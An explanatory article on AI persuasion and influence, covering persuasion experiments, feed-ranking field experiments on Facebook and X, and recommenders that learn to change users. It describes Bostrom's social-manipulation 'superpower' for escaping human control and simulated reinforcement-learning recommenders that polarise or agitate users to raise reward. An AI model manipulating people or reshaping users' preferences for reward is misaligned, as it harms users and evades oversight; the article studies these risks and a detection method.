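# The ability of AI systems to shape information and public opinion, and whether it is separate from general ability

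## What the question is and how influence is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now shape much of what people read, watch and argue about. Recommender systems are software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in feeds such as those on Facebook and YouTube. Many use engagement ranking, which puts first the items the user is most likely to click, reply to, share or keep watching. People also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about politics, among other subjects. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The same models can write for influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them.

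People disagree about how this influence relates to the rest of what AI can do. General capability is how well a system solves problems across many fields, and researchers usually summarise it from scores on many tests. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. If persuasive ability rises closely with general capability, anyone who tracks AI progress is already tracking its influence. If it does not, a system with unremarkable test scores might still change many people's opinions, and nobody would know without measuring influence directly.

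### Where the claim of a separate ability comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), his widely read book on machines far more intelligent than people. One chapter lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, they are intelligence amplification (an AI improving itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer what people do. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

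Bostrom lists manipulation and hacking as separate items, which suggests that a system could have one without the other, and he does allow for AIs with very different skill profiles. But he also thinks one strong skill can produce the others, since an AI that is good at AI research could build itself social skills. So the list supports the view that an AI's abilities can be uneven at a given moment, but is much weaker support for the view that they would stay uneven.

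On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The one-sentence post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, gives no reasons. It predicts which ability will pass the human level first, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are independent. Two abilities could improve together and still pass the human level years apart if that level is higher for one of them.

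*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a leading language model, argues that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well. Persuasive conversations are short, so a system can hold one without long-range planning, and it can learn by imitating skilled humans. Feedback is also cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. The essay also gives counterarguments. Humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so they should have few weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Political canvassing has small effects. What people profess right after a chat may not be what they believe, which makes the feedback a poor guide to lasting influence. The essay gives a 15% probability that highly competent persuasion will become feasible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over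 long periods, and 30% each to a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, but calls these numbers "very made-up".

By October 2025 Altman had a different worry, that a model the whole world talks to could gradually convince everyone of something without anyone intending it (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario requires one model with an enormous audience but not a brilliant arguer, so influence is "separate" from general ability in a different sense than in his 2023 post.

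### Three meanings of "separate"

In the statistical sense, influence is separate if general capability does not predict it. The test is to measure how far each of many models moves people's opinions and plot the results against general capability. If the points lie near a line, persuasiveness mostly reflects general capability, while a wide scatter means that other factors also affect it.

Bad measurements can also produce the same pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, needed about 1,000 conversations to estimate the effect of one group of human persuaders to within roughly 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Models that truly differ by a point would come out in a near-random order at that sample size. Comparing only the best models has a similar result,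 because their general capability hardly varies. A scatterplot with no clear trend is therefore weak evidence that influence is separate from general ability until someone has checked how much of the scatter is noise.

In the training meaning, the question is whether developers can raise a system's influence without raising its general capability. They would mostly do this in post-training, which shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text. A developer might build a reward model, a second model that predicts a score such as how far a reply will change someone's mind, and use it to select replies or train the language model. If the system becomes more persuasive while its scores on general capability tests stay the same, influence is separate in the training meaning. This can be true even when influence is not separate in the statistical meaning. Similarly,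 schoolchildren with high marks in reading tend to have high marks in arithmetic, yet a term of arithmetic drill raises only their arithmetic marks.

In the positional sense, influence comes more from controlling a channel than from skill. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* compares this to chess, where a far superhuman program will lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces. The essay argues that charisma works in much the same way. Personality cults relied on a poster on every street corner, and a car salesman can offer a test drive, but an AI does not automatically have either advantage.

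Position and capability aren't fully independent, though. People go to a chatbot because it is useful, so a model that answers well attracts a larger audience than a worse one. Altman told Cowen that about a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. General capability can therefore raise a model's influence by increasing its audience, even if it doesn't make the model argue better. A study that holds the audience fixed won't measure this effect.

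### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure influence with much the same basic design they used long before AI. They recruit participants, ask each one's opinion, and randomly assign them to a treatment group, which gets the persuasive message, or a control group, which doesn't. Then they ask again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the two groups afterwards, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

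The control group shows how much opinions change without the message. Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52 (invented numbers). The effect is 10 points, because 2 points of the treatment group's 12-point rise would have happened anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so the message is the only systematic difference between them. Asking people's opinions beforehand isn't strictly necessary, but adjusting for each person's starting opinion removes much of the noise.

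In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of opinion, participants gave their views on one of ten British policy proposals by answering three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them in real time with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control condition, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Because the control group also spent time typing to someone, only the content of the conversation differed. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. Between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants, depending on the study, left without giving a final answer. Even with random assignment, this could bias the results if one condition drove away more stubborn people than another. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated how far dropouts could have distorted the comparison between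 AI and human persuaders, and found that the difference remained.

A follow-up survey measures persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains later. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The later figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the remaining share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

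Estimates of persistence also depend on when and how opinion is measured, and they mean little without both details. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had chatbots argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, then surveyed participants again after five weeks. On an average of three survey items, 57% of the chatbots' effect remained. The effect on the share of participants who supported the policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so under 40% remained. Both results come from the same participants and conversations.

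Easier tests don't measure whether people change their minds, and they deserve much less trust. One shortcut is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely correlate with the real effect, but OpenAI based its "medium" persuasion rating for its o1 model mainly on them. Another shortcut is to use a language model in place of the person being persuaded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which language models try to talk a "voter", played by OpenAI's o4-mini, into a position. Smaller models compete well with larger ones, but this may not show that persuasiveness is separate from general ability in the statistical sense, because o4-mini may be swayed by very different things than a person would be.

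### Attitudes, behaviour and manipulation

Even a well-run survey experiment measures only how people answer a question. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, revisits a distinction between opinions and attitudes drawn by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues. An opinion is the answer someone usually gives when asked, while an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid a person or thing, and is closer to action. Researchers today mostly use "attitude" for both, which hides the difference. Some researchers instead measure feelings, such as affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political side as distinct from disagreement over policy.

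Influence on behaviour has to be measured separately from influence on attitudes. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the option to donate any part of it to Save the Children. When they offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of the earlier conversation on what people gave. They also cite previous work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a shift in survey responses can't be used to predict whether people will vote differently or get vaccinated.

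Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. Persuasion as defined here includes manipulation, but measuring the persuasive effect doesn't reveal it. A ten-point shift counts the same whether it was produced by sound evidence or invented statistics. Asking the audience doesn't help much either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how much participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). To detect manipulation, researchers have to examine the messages themselves.

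*Artificial Influence* counts as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant it to. People usually think of persuasion as deliberate, but the broader definition seems right for this subject. A feed that maximises clicks can change its readers' views without having any goal about those views, and a definition that required intent would exclude it.

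### Reach, effect and persistence

A large effect on a few people can matter less than a tiny effect on a great many. A simple way to compare the two is to multiply:

total influence = reach × effect per person × persistence

Reach is how many people encounter an influence and how often, though the simplest calculation counts each person once. The result is in person-points, where one person-point is one person moved by one point.

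An invented example shows how the terms trade off. A campaign holds 20,000 chatbot conversations that each shift opinion by 10 points, and 15% of the shift persists, for a total of 20,000 × 10 × 0.15 = 30,000 person-points. A platform changes its feed for 50 million people and shifts each person's opinion by 0.1 points. With the same persistence, the total is 50,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 750,000 person-points, 25 times as much. The campaign would need 500,000 conversations to match this.

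Small effects are hard for researchers to measure, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect reliably grows with the inverse square of its size. If answers vary by about 20 points from person to person, which is a plausible assumption, an experiment would need, by a standard calculation, about 64 people per group to detect a 10-point effect and about 640,000 per group to detect one of 0.1 points. By this estimate, almost nobody outside a platform could measure some of the influences that could matter most.

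Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, applies the same logic to real data. Allen and her co-authors ran experiments with 18,725 participants to test how vaccine-related links changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and combined those predictions with the number of Facebook users who had viewed each one. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were predicted to lower intentions more per view, but so few people saw them that unflagged, vaccine-sceptical content had an estimated 46 times the total impact. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, more than 50 million users viewed a single Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after a vaccination, over six times the views of all the flagged content together. This is decent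 support for the positional meaning, though only the views were measured on Facebook, and the effects were predicted from a survey.

Assumptions about how much of a survey effect carries over to real life can change which method of persuasion looks cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full survey effect would hold in real life. For the advertisement, they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain outside the survey, and used the lowest answer, 1%. Using the median answer, 14%, would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per voter, making it cheaper than the chatbot. Their finding about reach is more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw a paid offer to chat with the bot on Meta's platforms, 73 sent it at least two messages.

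The formula also leaves out rival messages. If two campaigns push equally hard in opposite directions, it gives each a large total even though average opinion stays the same. It doesn't account for what an AI conversation replaces, which might be a human canvasser, a misleading leaflet or nothing.

Repeated exposure is missing too, which probably made the invented example unfair to the feed. People open a feed every day, so new exposure can renew an effect before it fades, whereas a campaign chat happens once. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar point about companions and assistants, which needn't change anyone's mind permanently if the person keeps coming back. But the hundredth exposure may add nothing to the effect of the first ten. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

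Influence can also spread from person to person. Someone who changes their mind may persuade a friend who never saw the message. *Artificial Influence* adds a less direct route, in which many fake accounts make a view look popular and people drift towards what they think is the majority view. A standard experiment can't measure either effect, because it assumes that participants never talk to one another. If they do talk, some of the effect reaches the control group and the measured difference is too small.

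## Field experiments on the feeds of Facebook and X

Social media feeds are a clear test of whether influence can come from controlling what people see rather than from skill. The software that orders posts on Facebook or X (Twitter until 2023) can't argue, write a sentence or solve problems in other fields, but it determines which posts hundreds of millions of people see. If reordering posts changes opinions, a system can have political influence with almost no general capability.

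### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Platforms have to select which posts to show because nobody can read them all. Twitter's users were writing about 400 million posts a day and each reading only a few hundred, according to the paper *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*.

The software first gathers candidates. It discards clearly illegal material and narrows the rest to a manageable set, typically posts from accounts the user follows plus some from strangers. Next, models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance that this particular user will like each candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, which the company sets according to how much it values that action, and adds up the results:

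score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

It then sorts the posts by score, removes some, such as those the user has already seen, and adds advertisements. The user's clicks become training data for later predictions. A ranker like this scores each post by the user's likely immediate reaction, unlike systems that plan over a user's future behaviour.

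Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the photo scores 0.20 and the angry post 0.34, so the angry post goes first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 1 and the predictions stay the same, the scores become 0.11 and 0.07, and the photo goes first. A company can therefore change what everyone sees by editing one number, without improving its models.

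*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced the angry and hostile material but may have given people more posts they already agreed with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the feeds of 715 American X users, links the mismatch between feeds and users' values to tensions within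 engagement.

An audit can show what people saw and how they said they felt about it. To find out whether it changed their opinions, researchers have to alter the feeds of a random group.

### Four changes to Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. Meta could not block the results, and the academics took no money and had the final say over what they published.

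In the simplest experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. According to the project's own summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), political content on Facebook rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil content fell by 43%. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. But it had no significant effect on political knowledge, affective polarisation or polarisation over issues.

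A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarisation again didn't change significantly, but participants ended up knowing less about the news. Reshares carry a lot of misleading material and even more material from trustworthy sources, so removing them took away both.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the common worry that echo chambers polarise people. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers lowered the feed ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, which cut these posts from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, and exposure to the other side rose only modestly. The change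 had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect, but they could have missed a small one. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers around the average. If that spread is 20 points on a 100-point scale, the limit is 2.4 points, so an effect of one point per person could have gone undetected. Across the 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month, a one-point effect would add up to the immediate effect of about 18 million conversations with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders. There's no evidence that Facebook had such an effect.

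The same project produced another null result in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes the experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The team removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months, which cut exposure to the sources in those feeds by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed.

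Rizoiu thinks the study is good science but worries about what people will conclude from it. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so misleading material they missed stayed in the feed. This is a serious gap, since Allen estimates that most of the harm from vaccine content came from posts that fact-checkers never flagged. The experiment is decent evidence that removing known repeat offenders does little to change the average user's beliefs, but much weaker evidence that misinformation in general has no effect.

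### The dispute over the 2020 baseline

Meta was also changing its regular feed while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. As a result, the control group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues was using an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the study. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

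Bagchi and colleagues used separate data on links that Facebook users had viewed, and found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% from early November. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, and had not affected the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This rough calculation probably overcorrects, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also defined "untrustworthy" differently from Guess and colleagues, who counted any post by users with two or more reports against them.

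Outsiders can't determine the size of the correction, because Meta has never published the full list of measures or their dates. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes the twelve listed in a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. One measure estimated the probability that a post was hate speech or incitement and, for some posts, reduced distribution by the same percentage. Another demoted posts whose keywords suggested claims of voter fraud. Meta withdrew this second measure on 30 November and others in early December, so the control feed probably changed more than once during the experiment.

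Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers couldn't tell from it that the ranking system had changed partway through the experiment.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm shields people from untrustworthy content. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency measures probably made the two groups' exposure to untrustworthy sources differ more than usual, and their opinions still didn't measurably diverge. In Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment, however, the groups' feeds differed less than they otherwise would have, because Meta had already hidden some of the material the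 researchers wanted to remove.

### Experiments on X without the platform's help

Researchers who can't change a platform's ranking can still change what appears in a user's browser. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment that did this with 1,256 X users during the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

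In one experiment, the researchers left participants' feeds unchanged for three days, then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, they showed other participants extra hostile posts, taken from the feeds of people in the study. Each experiment had its own control group. The researchers measured how warmly participants felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised warmth by 2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

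Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But different people took part in the two experiments, and their feelings moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as we would expect if hostile posts affect those feelings. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with about three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation, which makes two degrees sound like a lot. Nobody knows how long the change lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment. Participants also rated their anger inside the feed, and it shifted by about five points in each direction, but this shift was no longer detectable in the final survey.

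Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent on X, so they suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts at little commercial cost. This suggestion is less secure, because the experiment couldn't reliably detect even a doubling of the reshare rate. Participants who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

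The method also suggests that some ways of shaping a feed do require general capability. An engagement ranker can promote hostile posts without recognising hostility, because it only has to predict replies. Demoting those posts on purpose requires software that can judge their content, and Piccardi and colleagues used a language model for this. More capable models could therefore give a platform's owner finer control over what its audience sees.

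*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers paid users to keep to a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

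Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

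The content of the feeds fits the direction of the shift. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues can't say whether anyone at X intended this. Years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, other researchers found that its algorithm favoured right-wing content.

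The shift is modest, at about 2.4 points with the same assumed spread of 20 points. That is less than a fifth of the immediate effect of one conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders. But the ranker produced it without making an argument, among people who were using X anyway. This is the best evidence from these experiments for the positional meaning, since controlling the order of posts was enough to move opinion, though it comes from one platform in one summer. The switch-on result depends on about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it.

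### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict between the Facebook and X results may come from differences in the size of effect each team could detect. The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, which is at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. The two-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found would be about 0.1 standard deviations if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The effects on the two platforms could therefore be small and similar, even though the studies found an effect only on X.

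Another explanation, from Gauthier and colleagues, is that removing an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects. People who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Facebook's users had used its algorithmic feed for years before 2020, so a chronological feed might still have shown them posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

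This would explain why switching off had no effect on either platform, but the evidence for it has gaps. Only 599 participants supplied recordings of their feeds after the experiment. The comparison between switching on and switching off is also not randomized, because users had picked their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a stronger wish for control. A cleaner test, which none of the Facebook experiments ran, would randomly assign the algorithm to some new accounts from the first day.

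If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, leaving the platform should have a larger effect than changing how it ranks posts. The evidence is mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, people who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

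The experiments also changed very different amounts of political material. Content about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 32% of the posts people viewed were about politics or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded users whose feeds contained almost none. Hostile posts were about a tenth of the feed, and the treatment cut exposure to them by 91%. How concentrated the change was seems to explain the different results better than how long it lasted, since this one-week experiment found an effect on affective polarisation and the longer ones, including Nyhan and colleagues' three-month study, didn't.

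It may also reconcile the three studies of X. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people colder towards the other party. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless detected no increase in affective polarisation from X's algorithm. The algorithm changes the amount of hostility in the feed much less than an extension that removes nearly all of it, and it adds entertainment as well. Self-reports can mislead too, because people who say a post made them feel worse about their opponents may be describing a reaction that passes within minutes.

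Results also depend on which outcomes are measured. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side are hard to shift in a few weeks, while fewer people have settled views about a new investigation or a foreign war. X's algorithm gave both Democrats and Republicans a more conservative mix of content, which could shift average opinion. If a ranker instead pushed each side further towards its own extreme, the average could stay the same, and the change would be visible only in measures of polarisation.

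### What experiments on individual users can't detect

In each of these experiments, the treatment and control groups shared the same platform and supply of posts, so comparing them does not reveal any effect that reached both groups.

Changes in what people publish are probably the most important example. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) emphasises that social media users also create and distribute its content. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that this predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. Politicians who notice this pattern have a reason to attack opponents more often, and newspapers have a reason to write angrier headlines. If they do, people with a chronological feed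 will also read the angrier headlines, as will people with no account. The experiment would show no difference between the groups even if the ranking had made politics nastier for everyone.

The incentive may be weaker than this suggests. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts overall got more than non-political posts. Rathje and colleagues measured sharing, which shows that the incentive exists but not how much politicians and publishers have changed in response.

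Averages can also hide effects on small groups. Rizoiu reports that the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users got about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups from untrustworthy sources. This group contains nearly six million people, but a representative sample of 16,000 would include only 400 of them, about 200 in each half of the experiment. That is too few to detect anything but a large effect. If a few thousand of the six million became willing to threaten election officials, institutions would notice long before researchers could detect the change in a survey.

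To measure effects on politicians and publishers, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole region or country and compare what they produced there with what they produced in similar places where the ranking stayed the same. Meta or X could do this, but outside researchers can't. None of the experiments covered TikTok, whose feed became an issue in Romania's annulled presidential election. Meta had no comparable research partnership for the 2024 US election, according to Jackson, and had by then made its platforms harder for academics to study. It ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so even Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment is no longer possible there.

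## Recommender systems that learn to change their users

A recommender system that ranks content by predicted clicks can change people's opinions as a side effect. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the more worrying possibility that a system rewarded for engagement can increase its reward by changing its users, if that makes them more predictable or easier to engage.

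*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem in terms of prediction. Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting or because the users become more predictable, and nobody can tell from the accuracy figure alone which has happened.

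### Why this needs no understanding or intention

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes Russell's concern as being about recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The software shows an item, records a reward such as a click, and adjusts itself so that choices followed by high rewards become more common. If angry videos on Monday tend to be followed by longer viewing on Friday, training can make the software show more angry videos, even though it has no concept of anger.

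This can only happen if Friday's viewing counts when the software learns from Monday's choice. A short-sighted system maximises the next click. A far-sighted one maximises a long-run total:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

Here γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 every future click counts as much as the present one.

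An invented example shows the difference over ten steps. A calm user gives a reward of 1.0 for a balanced item and 0.8 for a provocative one. The provocative item also makes the user agitated, and every provocative item after that gives a reward of 2.0. The short-sighted system always picks the balanced item, because 1.0 is more than 0.8, and its total reward is 10. With γ at 1, the far-sighted system picks the provocative item every time, getting 0.8 once and then 2.0 nine times, for a total of 18.8. This leaves the user agitated, which doesn't lower the total because the reward doesn't include the user's state of mind.

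Agitating the user gives a higher total even over two steps, since 0.8 + 2.0 is more than 1.0 + 1.0. With more steps, a smaller gain per item is enough. Over ten steps, each later provocative item only has to give more than about 1.02. But if agitated users tended to quit the platform, the long-run total would fall, and a system optimizing that total would tend to keep them calm. The argument therefore depends on facts about users that the example assumes.

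Short-sighted systems aren't entirely safe either, because they have an incentive to exploit a user who is already agitated, even though they have none to agitate a calm one. Recommenders often show a few items at random to learn what a user likes. If one of these were provocative, it would agitate the user, and the short-sighted system would then keep choosing provocative items for their immediate reward of 2.0 (assuming that balanced items now earn less). If this happened at the third step, the system would earn 16.8 in total.

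### Simulated recommenders

Krueger and colleagues found that a system can learn to pursue later rewards without anyone designing it to. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which always earned half a point more immediately but lost a full point at the next step. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so the program should have taken the extra half point every time. With a basic learning method, it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often gave up the half point for the later gain. Q-learning, another common method, failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training.

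A company could cause the same problem by testing several versions of its ranking system and keeping whichever retains the most users after a few months. Even if each version optimized only for short-term results, the company would still be selecting for long-run effects, including effects on users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They programmed the users to become more interested in whatever topic it put first, so some change was guaranteed, and they tested whether population-based training would increase it. With this training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted faster and further. But the extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. They also tried moving each recommender between separate groups of users, so that it couldn't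 benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "user tampering". A recommender engages in it if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where its recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. This definition doesn't require the software to have beliefs or a plan.

In their simulation, a Q-learning program recommended 30 items to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed, loosely based on research into social media, that seeing items from the opposing side made users more attached to their own. The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leaning.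 It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It didn't tamper with centrists, because it had no way to change their preferences.

A simpler program, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training still settled on tampering, but the result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a company would lose little by giving up tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of the random recommendations would have polarised users too.

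Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to detect whether a recommender would change its users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender. To judge whether a change is suspicious, they compare the simulated preferences with users' starting preferences and with those they would develop under random recommendations.

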